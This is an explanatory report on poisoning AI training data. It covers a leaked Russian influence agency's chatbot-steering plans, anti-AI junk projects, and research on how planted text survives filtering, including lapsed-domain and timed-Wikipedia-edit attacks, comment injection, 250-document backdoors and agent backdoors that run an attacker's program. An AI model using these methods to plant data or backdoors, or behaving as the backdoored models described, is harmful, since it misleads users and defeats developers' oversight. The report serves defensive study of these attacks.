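It is unclear what the agency meant by "training". An outside firm cannot train ChatGPT, and the quotation marks suggest that the planners did not mean it literally. They may have meant presenting articles to chatbots in conversation, or getting the articles into the search results that chatbots use. The 500 could refer to articles, sessions or prompts. JAMnews is clearer about the purpose of the Armenian project, which was to get systems such as ChatGPT to give answers about politicians that suited the Kremlin. The papers show that the agency intended to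 steer AI systems, but not that it had a workable way to do it.

### Testing the leak

All of this depends on whether the files are genuine. Most do not carry the agency's logo, and they appear to have been obtained by hackers, which forgers often claim about their own documents. European officials and researchers told Baker and Bengani that they believed the files were genuine, partly because the proposals resembled papers from the same agency that the US Justice Department and European newspapers had disclosed in 2024. The resemblance alone is weak evidence, since a forger could have studied those papers.

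Bloomberg therefore looked for evidence outside the leak. The domain name system matches each website's name with the numerical address of the server that hosts it, and some companies keep dated records of past entries. The leaked screenshots of the operation's publishing software showed 42 websites. Baker and Bengani used these records to confirm that all 42 had existed. Almost all had been at a single address in Russia that also appears in the leaked documents.

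A forger would have found it very hard to add backdated entries to records that other companies kept. But someone who already knew about the server could still have written false documents about it, so the test is stronger evidence for the screenshots than for any particular plan.

Another file separately supports the leak's authenticity. In September 2025, someone left severed pigs' heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris, and a Serbian court later convicted three men. The file is an internal report on the operation, with photographs of the heads before delivery that, according to Laine and colleagues, had never been public. They also warn that many of the leaked files have no clear author, so a given plan could have come from the agency, the presidential administration or somewhere else.

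Thomas Rid, a political scientist and historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, told T-Online that he assumes the leak is genuine, osna.fm reports. Germany's domestic intelligence agency said it knew of the leak and was still assessing it.

### What the agency tells its funders

Rid also made the main argument against taking the agency's papers at face value. He argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024, after the earlier leak, that the agency oversells its results to the people who fund it. The two positions are compatible, because a genuine report to a client can still be full of exaggeration.

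The new files further support him. In one, the agency claims 86 million views for a false story that Volodymyr Zelenskyy bought his mother apartments in Dubai. By its own account, only 10 million of those came from posts by the 19 "project contractors" who spread it. In another, the agency claims 10.6 million views for a story about a French villa supposedly owned by Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. Pashinyan later won the June 2026 election decisively, and the view count doesn't show whether the story reduced his margin.

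The knowledge-base plans share this weakness. Every monthly target in the German project measures work done, such as articles edited and images made, rather than how often a chatbot repeats an edited claim, so the agency could meet every target without changing a single answer. The agency may also have reported work it had not finished. The paper describes the English version of a fake think tank as launched, and Baker and Bengani date what appears to be the same paper to 15 January 2026. But according to Laine and colleagues, the think tank's site in the leaked screenshot was not registered until 30 March, though it may have had an earlier address.

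Publicity also counts as a result. The report on the pigs' heads ends with a long list of news articles about them. Laine and colleagues quote a leaked message whose writer argues that taking part in influence campaigns worldwide strengthens Russia's image as a global power. A client who believes this would welcome alarmed coverage of a plan to corrupt ChatGPT.

Rid's objection is mainly about results, but it also complicates the question of intent. A firm that sells influence has an obvious reason to put AI in its plans for 2026, whether or not its staff believe they can affect AI systems. Even if they don't, the papers show that the agency thought its Kremlin clients would want AI systems steered. The papers also prove that at least one Russian contractor works to monthly quotas of this kind, which makes volume targets a more credible explanation for the Pravda network, although they do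 not prove that TigerWeb has such quotas.

### The Armenian copies of Wikipedia

Part of the Armenian plan may have gone ahead. A proposal dated 14 April 2026 describes a clone of Wikipedia containing invented crimes by a leading politician. Editors would track which pages drew the most readers and insert their own narratives there. The agency promised 5,000 daily visitors within three months, a deadline that fell weeks after the 7 June election.

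Baker and Bengani found three sites that resembled the plan. They shared an internet address, dated from January and carried pages about Armenia copied from the Russian-language Wikipedia. Somebody had removed references to the dissolution of the Soviet Union from the page on the Armenian diaspora. The hosting provider suspended all three sites on 9 June, two days after the vote, and did not explain why.

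The evidence of a connection with the agency is circumstantial. The proposal called for hosting in Turkey to hide Russia's role, and the company that hosted one of the three sites had an office there. According to a leaked brochure, a group called SNG-Media works with the agency. Its news sites had credited photographs to the same clone, although the pictures were available elsewhere. These details make a link likely, but none of the leaked papers that Baker and Bengani describe mentions the three sites. The two reporters also don't describe any chatbot repeating a claim from the sites.

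Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, told Bloomberg that rival versions of Wikipedia rarely succeed for long because their owners lack the editors to keep them current. Ruwiki, an openly Russian copy that began in 2023, is a partial exception, though unlike the agency's clones it did not have to hide who ran it. It has expanded into other languages used in Russia, and it describes the 2022 massacre in Bucha as a "provocation".

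Rogers's doubt is strong if the aim is to win regular readers or rank high in search results, but it matters less for training data. A crawler needs to visit a page only once, and an archive can keep the page even if the site disappears a month later. The three clones were online for up to five months, long enough to be archived, though only a search of the archives could show whether they were.

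Katerina Sedova, a former State Department official, worries more about small languages than about English, because AI companies may have too few specialists who can spot manipulative sources in those languages. Armenian would be an obvious example. However, the three sites Bloomberg found were in Russian, which has far more text online and far more people able to check it.

### Open opponents of AI

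Some people say openly that they want to damage AI models. Poison Fountain, an anonymous project that appeared in January 2026, states this as its purpose. Its founders consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity, and they ask website operators to help deliver corrupted text to AI companies' crawlers. They aim to degrade a model rather than make it repeat a particular story.

The group's public declaration is the most direct evidence of intent in any of these cases, and no leak or server analysis was needed to obtain it. But even a small group can declare a very large ambition, so the declaration doesn't show how many websites have joined, how much of the corrupted text crawlers have collected, or whether any developer has trained on it.

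The purpose of the Reddit forum r/poisonai is clear from its name. In June 2026, in an incident associated with the forum, the search engine DuckDuckGo gave an AI-written answer saying that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The company then fixed the answer. Although Trump is among the most written-about people alive, there may have been a data void on whether he had rabies, because no reliable outlet had any reason to publish an article saying that he did not. A few joking posts could have been the only sources on that question.

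A claim this absurd is unlikely to deceive anyone, because readers notice the error at once. The joke therefore does more to discredit the product than to influence its output.

Fear of machine intelligence is only one reason for polluting training data. Many writers, artists and website owners object that AI companies took their work without permission or payment. A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but DFRLab notes that crawlers can ignore it. Owners whose requests are ignored may see corrupted text as the only protection available. The argument is that it harms nobody who respects the request and makes taking the work more expensive for those who do not.

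Pollution can harm people other than those who take the text. If a model becomes worse at medicine or programming, this can harm patients or the users of a faulty program, who may not know that a model was involved. DFRLab considers smaller developers and makers of open models more exposed than the largest companies, because they depend more on public collections of text and are less likely to filter them rigorously. A campaign against the AI industry could therefore do more damage to a university's model than to OpenAI's.

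A president can withstand a false rumour that he has died of rabies, and thousands of reporters are ready to correct it. If a chatbot falsely described a private person as dead or as a criminal, that person would have much less help correcting the claim.

Supporters of poisoning can answer that AI companies are responsible for checking what they collect, and that a model a few pranksters can corrupt was never safe to rely on. This is a fair criticism of the companies, but it still leaves the patient and the private person with no say in whether the model is poisoned.

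Declared aims are limited evidence of intent, because participants can be sincere but wrong about whom they are helping. In the Social Design Agency leak, Laine and colleagues found a plan to deface a Paris monument to Charles de Gaulle in the name of Ukrainian nationalists. The planners expected the vandals to be caught, so they required vandals who believed they were working for Ukraine. If questioned, the vandals would have described their motives honestly but been wrong about who was behind the operation. Nothing suggests that a state has used Poison Fountain or r/poisonai in this way, but it would be hard for members of an anonymous project to know.

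## How planted text gets into training data

Text planted on a web page gets into a model's training data only if a crawler fetches the page and the developer's software keeps it. That software discards most pages. The companies with the strongest models do not publish their methods in full, but *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, details the methods used to build Dolma 3, the text collection used to train that model.

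### From crawl to corpus

Suppose Common Crawl has fetched the page that accuses Ostrey's water authority of hiding a cholera outbreak. The archive holds the page's code, from which the institute's software extracts the readable text. Rules then remove pages that come from blocklisted spam and pornography sites, are very short or very long, are full of symbols, repeat themselves or contain stock spam phrases. A classifier removes text not in English. A few ordinary English paragraphs about Ostrey would probably pass, and a new website is unlikely to be on any blocklist.

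Next the software looks for duplicates. The table shows how many web documents remained after each step.

| Step in building Dolma 3 | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Start: 104 releases of Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| Rules and language classifier | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
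| Selection for the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

The final mix held about one document for every 80 in the starting collection. Much of the duplication is innocent, because Common Crawl visits the same sites repeatedly. Removing copies works against networks such as Pravda that repeat one article on many sites, but it can also help a polluter. Among near-copies, the institute kept the most recently crawled version, so a page that somebody had slightly altered would replace its older, clean version.

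Other developers order the steps differently. *CuraWeb* (2026) first removed exact copies from its English collection, which cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. A blocklist of spam and adult sites then removed only 2.3 billion more.

The last step depends on a quality score. The institute trained a classifier to tell helpful explanations and chatbot conversations from ordinary web text. It then sorted the pages by topic and score and drew more heavily on those with high scores, repeating some of them several times in the training mix. A clear, well-organised falsehood about Ostrey could therefore score well and be repeated, and no one checks at any stage whether a cholera outbreak took place.

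### Junk that crawlers have already collected

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested such filters on documents from Poison Fountain, the anonymous project that feeds corrupted text to AI companies' crawlers. They collected 2,000 documents in August 2026 and checked a sample of 322 by hand. They found invented facts, misused programming functions or broken logic in 68% of the sample. They then ran all 2,000 documents through their own reproductions of four public filtering pipelines.

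The results for ordinary text depended almost entirely on the pipeline. DCLM-baseline kept 0.1% of the documents, FineWeb kept 13.0% and C4 kept 50.8%. Most of the removals by the strict pipelines came from a single formatting rule, which did not detect the errors and removed genuine technical documentation at an even higher rate. FineWeb kept just 0.3% of the real documentation that Zhang and colleagues tried. For computer code, the StarCoder2 pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's output and 95.0% of ordinary code from the software-sharing site GitHub. That comparison assumes that somebody first uploads the bad code to a public repository, since StarCoder2 does not take code from web pages.

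A crawler must fetch planted text before a filter can let it through. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl's releases for January to June 2026 and found 564 distinct junk documents from three sites that people had disclosed on Reddit. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain. The rest came from two "tarpits", programs that answer a crawler with an endless maze of generated pages to waste its time. The developers of Poison Fountain and the tarpits ran all three sites. The researchers checked one independent website that had joined Poison Fountain, and it did not appear in Common Crawl at all, so the search found no text from the project's volunteers. The 564 documents are also a tiny fraction of the six releases, which each hold roughly two billion pages.

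One page from the tarpit Nepenthes got further, into FineWeb, a finished collection that developers can download. Zhang and colleagues found it when they scanned more than 443 million FineWeb documents. The text was nonsense (it included "the Red Sox against the Dutch"), but FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. The crawl it came from had captured 34 Nepenthes pages, so one surviving page is roughly consistent with the 3% survival rate in their reproduction of the pipeline. This single page was harmless, but it shows that generated junk can get from a website into a published training set without anyone breaking in.

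### Lapsed domains and timed edits

The owners of those sites had to wait for a crawler to find them. An earlier paper, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), described two ways to alter material that dataset makers had already chosen.

The first method is to buy lapsed domains that some image collections still list. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses with captions, and each developer who uses it downloads the images afresh. Some of the domains on such lists have since lapsed, and anyone who buys one controls what later downloaders receive from it. At July 2023 prices, buying enough domains to control 0.01% of the images in a typical collection cost $60 a year or less.

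An attacker could replace about 40,000 images in LAION-400M by buying the lapsed domains that hosted them. Researchers replaced only 1,000 in a private copy of the collection and trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the label they wanted in 60% of trials. The researchers also bought a few lapsed domains linked from each of ten collections, served no images from them, and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

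A text archive such as Common Crawl is less exposed to this trick because it stores the pages themselves. Buying a domain affects what the crawler collects later but does not change earlier releases.

The second method uses Wikipedia, which offers developers periodic snapshots of all its articles. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot preserves whatever an article contained when it was copied. Articles were copied in a predictable order, so an attacker could time an edit to appear just before the copying. From 18 months of editing records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could reach 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Editing is free, so this method has no equivalent of the $60 cost. The researchers made no edits, and they expected blocks and limits on editing speed to keep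 a real attacker well below these figures.

A snapshot can stay in use for years. Dolma 3, released in late 2025, took its Wikipedia text from March 2023. An edit that volunteers reverted within the hour could still be in the training data more than two years later.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used the first method. In two collections, they found one domain that fitted the pattern, and its new owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They warned the dataset makers, who then added cryptographic hashes to six collections. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different code, so a downloader can reject any image that no longer matches. The most popular download tool gained an option to check the hashes, but several collections released after the warning had none. Wikimedia's researchers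 acknowledged the problem with snapshots, but the paper does not record any change to how Wikipedia makes them.

Checking hashes stops this attack but can discard much of the data. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners had resized or re-encoded many of the others for ordinary reasons. A strict check would discard those 1.8 million images, nearly all presumably harmless.

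### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia and lapsed domains supply only a small part of a modern text collection. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether an attacker could reach the rest by posting comments on ordinary websites. Their method, HalfLife, splits the journey into three steps and estimates the probability of each one, given that the text has passed the steps before it:

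$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered})$$

The first factor is the chance that a crawled page has a comment section. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4%. The second factor is the chance that a planted comment survives text extraction. To measure it, they replaced existing comments on archived pages with planted ones, averaging about 38 words. The planted text survived in 71.9% of cases.

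The third factor comes from Dolma 3's own filters. The general rules let through 28.8% of the altered pages, the English filters 40.4% of those, and the quality threshold 47.1% of what remained, or 5.5% overall. Pages with their original comments did slightly better, at 7.2%. The product is

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.)

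An attacker who wants $n$ planted documents in the finished corpus must try to plant text on about $n/P(\text{include})$ pages. Graf and colleagues use $n = 250$, the number of documents that was enough to install a backdoor in the 2025 experiments by Anthropic and its British partners. That gives about 190,000 attempts, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

Most of those attempts would fail, because the figure includes crawled pages without comments. If 3.4% succeeded, the attacker would post roughly 6,400 comments. But many comment sections require an account. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, the researchers found only 84,429 that took posts without an account. An attacker limited to such pages would have to try about 820,000 pages to find enough. Either number is within reach of a commercial spammer, let alone a state. It is less clear that 250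 short comments at the foot of other people's articles would be as effective as 250 documents that researchers wrote for the purpose.

Wikipedia and the textbook site Wikibooks together supply 6.67 million of the 9.97 billion documents in Dolma 3's pool, or 0.067%. Because 0.13% is larger, Graf and colleagues also conclude that comments could affect more data than all of Wikipedia. But 0.13% is the chance that one attempt succeeds. It becomes a share of the data only if the attacker posts on every page in the crawl that has comments, which would be more than eight billion of the 252.6 billion documents at the start of Dolma 3. An attacker who stopped once 250 comments had survived into the pool would have reached 0.0000025% of it.

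The two percentages also have different bases. Wikipedia's is a share of the documents left after filtering, while 0.13% is a share of the pages before filtering, which removes most clean pages too. If pages with comments survive filtering about as often as others, the hypothetical attack on every comment section would affect around 2% of the filtered pool. The comparison therefore understates the theoretical maximum, but it can't be used to predict what a real attacker would achieve.

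The estimate has other weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. For ethical reasons, they posted only on private test copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, with its default settings. Live sites have spam filters and moderators, either of which could delete a comment before a crawler arrived. The 5.5% comes from one open pipeline. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the same text survived at rates from 0.1% to 50.8%, which suggests that another developer's filters could make the figure several times higher or lower. Nobody outside the leading companies knows which pages they crawl or what they discard. The 0.13% is best treated as a rough figure for Dolma 3, and it could easily be ten times too high for a site-by-site campaign against a commercial model.

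Advertising lets anyone with money place text on thousands of reputable pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in the more than a million advertising slots they examined in Common Crawl. Almost 93% of the slots were containers that a reader's browser fills by running a script, so Common Crawl had archived them empty, like Glassbridge's pages. When the researchers revisited 10,000 pages with software that runs scripts, most advertisements loaded, but inside separate frames whose text does not become part of the page. The little text that did appear in the page came from Google's automatic suggestions or stray code, not from advertisers. The study left out sponsored articles, which publishers approve individually and which look like any other article to a crawler.

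### Defences and what they miss

Graf and colleagues suggest three changes to how developers build a corpus but have not tested any of them. One is to remove readers' comments, or to filter them more strictly than the article above them. This would keep out text planted in comments wherever software can recognise a comment. It would also discard readers' corrections and, if applied broadly, the answers on help forums, where the replies are the useful part. It would not keep out a false article on the polluter's own website.

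Another defence is to track provenance, meaning where each piece of text came from, and to give less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts. That would also penalise many honest blogs that accept them. Zhang and colleagues suggest the narrower step of blocking sites that people have publicly identified as sources of junk. Besides the 564 documents from disclosed sites, they found 4,353 in Common Crawl from two sites run by the developer of Iocaine, another tarpit. No Reddit post in their data had disclosed those two sites, so a blocklist built from the posts would have missed 88.5% of the junk. Few of the Iocaine pages would have reached a training corpus, since text filters remove nearly all of Iocaine's output, but better-written material from undisclosed sites could get past both the blocklist and the filters.

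The third idea is to compare snapshots of a page from different dates and treat new user comments as suspect. A burst of identical comments on thousands of old pages would stand out, but a single new comment would not, because people add honest ones all the time. Comparison also doesn't work for a page with no history, such as the new one about Ostrey.

For reasons unrelated to security, some developers already have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects planted text, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, paraphrase several hundred poisoned documents in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents. A trigger phrase meant to make a model give unsafe answers survived in 6.7%, though the unsafe content itself remained in 70%. Claims that one company was better than its rival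 survived in 65.3%.

Rewriting therefore defends well against backdoors that depend on an odd string of characters, but poorly against steering, because a faithful paraphrase is supposed to preserve what a text claims. A false claim would remain, in better English, which may help it pass a quality filter. The test did not measure how many true statements the rewriting lost or garbled.

### Filtering out propaganda by topic

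All these defences avoid judging what a text says. The Latvian company Tilde did judge content when it built TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026), the company first blocked websites that Latvia's media regulator and similar bodies had banned for propaganda or disinformation, but still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian text.

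They then used a statistical method to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups, based on which words tend to occur together. They deleted every group whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

The filter selects by subject, so it does not separate a Kremlin article about Bucha from an investigation of the massacre by exiled Russian journalists. Both would probably land in a group about war and be deleted. Russian-language histories of the Soviet famines would probably be deleted too, as would writing by gay Russians along with attacks on them. A story about Zelenskyy's mother's apartments might be grouped with text about property or celebrities and kept. Bergmanis and colleagues do not report how much of the deleted text was propaganda or how much propaganda remained. The topic filter covered only Russian, but the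 Pravda network also publishes in most of the other languages TildeOpen supports.

These losses may be acceptable, since a small company cannot read billions of documents and its model can still learn about the war from Ukrainian, Polish or English sources. But a model trained on little Russian text about the war may have less to counter any propaganda that remains. To judge whether the losses are worth accepting, someone would have to read a sample of the deleted groups and count the propaganda and the journalism. This would take few resources compared with the 1.5 million hours of processor time used to train the model.

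### Official guidance

Six security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published advice in NSA, CISA, FBI and partners' *AI Data Security* (2025). CISA, the American agency for civilian cybersecurity, says in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) that the intended readers include defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

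The guidance adopts much of Carlini and colleagues' work. It repeats the $60 and 6.5% figures and recommends hashes for collections of web addresses. It advises Wikipedia and similar sites to copy articles in random order, or to hold back a snapshot until editors have reviewed recent changes. It also advises organisations to record where their data came from in a signed log that nobody can alter undetected.

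These measures protect data from tampering after somebody has vouched for it. NSA, CISA, FBI and partners concede that text crawled from the open web has no trusted original to compute a hash from and no curator to notice a malicious edit. They suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites. That would stop a lone hoaxer, but the Pravda network puts the same story on dozens of sites. Agreement between sites is useful evidence only when they are independent, and establishing that takes an investigation like VIGINUM's of 193 websites.

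Two of the other recommendations look weaker in light of later research. The agencies advise removing statistically unusual text before training, but Zhang and colleagues found that Poison Fountain's text was more predictable to a language model than ordinary web pages, so such a filter would tend to keep it. The agencies also suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poison. However, the experiments behind the 250-document figure, published later in 2025, showed that the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor hardly grew as the training data did.

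The guidance calls filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and says that prescribing exact methods is impractical for now. It advises organisations not to use web-crawled data that they cannot check properly. But few of the intended readers train large models from scratch, and most buy or download one already trained on web data. The agencies advise them to ask the supplier for a formal certificate that the model is free from *known* compromised data, which a developer could honestly sign without ever having looked for planted text.

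## What planted text does to a trained model

A model can train on planted text and behave no differently. Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model without the suspect text, so researchers measure the effect by training smaller models of their own, with and without a known amount of planted text. The amount needed to change a model depends on the aim. A few hundred documents can install a simple backdoor. Planted text can also shift a model's preference between two companies, but most of the shift disappears when the model is trained to be an assistant. Making a model worse at everything would take far more text than any known polluter could plant.

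### A backdoor from 250 documents

The figure of 250 documents comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights), on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in each model's training text. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in its input, and to write normally otherwise.

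To detect gibberish automatically, the researchers used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of $T$ tokens, it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Random tokens have a far higher perplexity. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

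The result was surprising because earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed share means more documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% would have been 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Their 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of that model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text. The share was more than twenty times smaller for the larger model, yet the attack worked about equally well, possibly because larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

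The pattern held for other backdoors. The researchers continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and made it switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, and hardly at all on their share of the data. The researchers also poisoned the fine-tuning of a finished assistant so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

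### What the 250-document result leaves open

Other writers have turned this result into a rule about poisoning in general. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, a 2026 survey of security threats, presents as a key finding that "poisoning efficacy depends on the absolute number of poison samples". According to the survey, the International AI Safety Report of 2025 used the result to question whether larger datasets dilute the risk. That is a fair reading for backdoors, but it does not follow that 250 documents can make a model treat a claim as true.

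A trigger phrase is a special case because it appears nowhere else in the training text, so the 250 planted documents are the only evidence of what should follow it. In that context the poison rate is effectively 100%, however large the corpus. A false claim about the capital of Australia would have to compete with every page that mentions Canberra. The cholera story about Ostrey falls between the two, since few other pages discuss the town's water. Souly and colleagues did not test false claims of either kind.

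The results also suggest that 250 planted documents don't make a model worse in general. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote coherent text. In the fine-tuning experiments, the poisoned assistants did about as well on standard tests as clean ones.

Gibberish is also easy to teach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. Hu, Hu and colleagues came closer to testing such an attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents, which carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The poison, 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, taught the agents to run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared.

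In the most successful version, the largest agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 51.9% for the middle size and 13.1% for the smallest. All three had trained on the same amount of text, so the larger agents' higher rates did not come from additional poison. A second kind of trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest agent.

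A poison rate of 0.1% meant roughly half a million documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with the weaker trigger. With one training run at each amount, the attack succeeded on 20.0% of prompts at the full rate and 1.4% with 2,500 documents. That is ten times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Hu and colleagues tested their agents after several further rounds of clean training. Even so, citations of the 250 figure should include what those documents made the model do.

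### Shifting a preference

Steering requires planted text to change a model's answers to ordinary questions that contain no trigger. Graf and colleagues, who estimated how often planted comments survive into a finished corpus, also trained models to test the effect of such comments. They chose three pairs of competitors: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the first company, on grounds such as safety or cost. They planted 40 of these in the training text and kept 20 for testing.

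The test compared the probabilities a model gave two versions of an answer, identical except that the companies' names were swapped. A model with no preference would favour the chosen company about half the time. The researchers tested each model twice, first as a base model and then after instruction tuning on clean data. The table shows how many percentage points higher each poisoned model scored than a clean model of the same size, and how much of that difference remained after tuning.

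| Parameters | 0.1% poison: base, then tuned | Share kept | 0.001% poison: base, then tuned | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6, then 7.4 | 40% | 3.0, then 1.8 | 60% |
| 150 million | 20.1, then 5.6 | 28% | 4.7, then 3.1 | 66% |
| 260 million | 19.6, then 4.9 | 25% | 6.5, then 4.2 | 65% |
| 709 million | 20.7, then 0.9 | 4% | 11.1, then 1.5 | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0, then 2.6 | 14% | 11.2, then 2.3 | 21% |

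In the largest base model, cutting the poison rate a hundredfold removed less than half of the effect. This resembles the earlier finding of a near-constant number. Graf and colleagues gave each model about 40 tokens of text per parameter, so a model with ten times as many parameters trained on ten times as much text. The 65-million-parameter model at a poison rate of 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% therefore trained on similar amounts of poison, about 260,000 and 284,000 tokens. Their base versions shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. Other pairs in the data match less closely, but the number of poisoned tokens seems to matter for preferences too, at least before instruction tuning.

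The largest model had trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest, so the rise from 3.0 to 11.2 points at the lower rate does not show that larger models are easier to persuade.

The test made it easier for the planted text to shift the base models' answers, because its questions resembled the planted ones and came in the same format, so little clean text competed with the planted answers. The figures in the table are for comments laid out like a chat transcript, which few real comments resemble. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels to make the text look more like an ordinary comment, the base models shifted almost as much. After instruction tuning, the effect at the higher poison rate was 0.1 points in the 709-million-parameter model and −0.3 in the largest. The negative shift is in the opposite direction from the one the poison was meant to cause, so differences of this size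 are probably noise. Some of the other shifts of 2 or 3 points may also be noise, because there were only 20 test questions for each pair of companies.

The planted text was also very repetitive. At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, the largest model trained on about 520,000 poisoned tokens. If each question and answer took 50 tokens, the model saw about 10,000 copies in total, or about 260 of each of the 40 texts. At 0.1%, it would have seen each text about 26,000 times. Many developers delete passages that recur this often, but the experiment did not apply that step to the planted text.

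These results are not enough to conclude that none of the shift would survive in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The share kept fell from 40% to 14% as models grew twentyfold, but the fall was uneven, and the 709-million-parameter model kept less than the largest one. At the lower poison rate, the three smallest models all kept around 60% to 66%, and the decline appears only in the two largest. The number of points that survived at that rate shows no trend, rising from 1.8 to 4.2 and then falling to 2.3. Every model also received the same instruction tuning, which is far less than a commercial developer would do.

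The topic matters too. The web has many opinions favoring Boeing and many favoring Airbus, and instruction tuning may bring a model back to the balance it learned from them. A model trained on only one, false account of Ostrey's water supply has no such balance to return to. The false claim might last longer than a preference between aircraft makers, or it might be too rare for the model to retain at all. None of these experiments tested an obscure false fact.

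In *Puppets or partners?*, Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) argue that a sustained political campaign could give AI models lasting biases. They cite a medical poisoning study and research in which 25 to 100 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 corrupted a model during fine-tuning. Those examples made up 0.5% to 2% of a small dataset that a developer or its contractors would normally control, so they are weak evidence about the effect of posts on the open web. Graf and colleagues' experiment resembles propaganda more closely, and most of the bias it produced did not last.

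### Medical errors

Alber, Yang and colleagues published the medical study, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, summarises it as a simulated attack on a popular training dataset. The dataset was the Pile, a public collection that includes medical papers. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the researchers used AI to generate 150,000 false medical articles in 24 hours. They then replaced small parts of the Pile with these articles and trained models on the result.

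In the most cited experiment, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, which took 2,000 articles. Harmful content in the model's output increased by 4.8%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, explains that this figure refers to completions of adversarial prompts, which are designed to draw out harmful statements. A patient asking an ordinary question might see a different rate.

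These accounts leave unclear whether 4.8% is a relative increase or a number of percentage points. If a clean model gave harmful answers 7% of the time, a relative increase of 4.8% would add a third of a percentage point, while an increase of 4.8 points would make such answers about two-thirds more common. TechSpot also reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the same poison rate. Small models make many medical errors without any poison, so that figure means little without the clean model's error rate.

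The researchers estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles, which would cost under $100 to generate. The estimate depends on a much larger model responding in the same way to the same share of poison, 0.001%. It also leaves out the work of getting the articles into the training data. The researchers inserted theirs directly, whereas a real attacker would have to get 40,000 of them past crawlers and filters. The researchers had no way to change the training data of GPT-4 or Llama 2, although NYU Langone, the hospital system where they work, describes the misinformation as going into those models.

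The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests of medical knowledge. These tests mostly consist of exam questions from across medicine, so a model could get every vaccine question wrong and lose very few marks. Many also ask a model to pick the right answer from a list, which is a different task from writing a paragraph of advice. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that health systems should not use benchmark scores as their main evidence that a model is safe. For tools that look up documents while they answer, it describes malicious instructions hidden in those documents as a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

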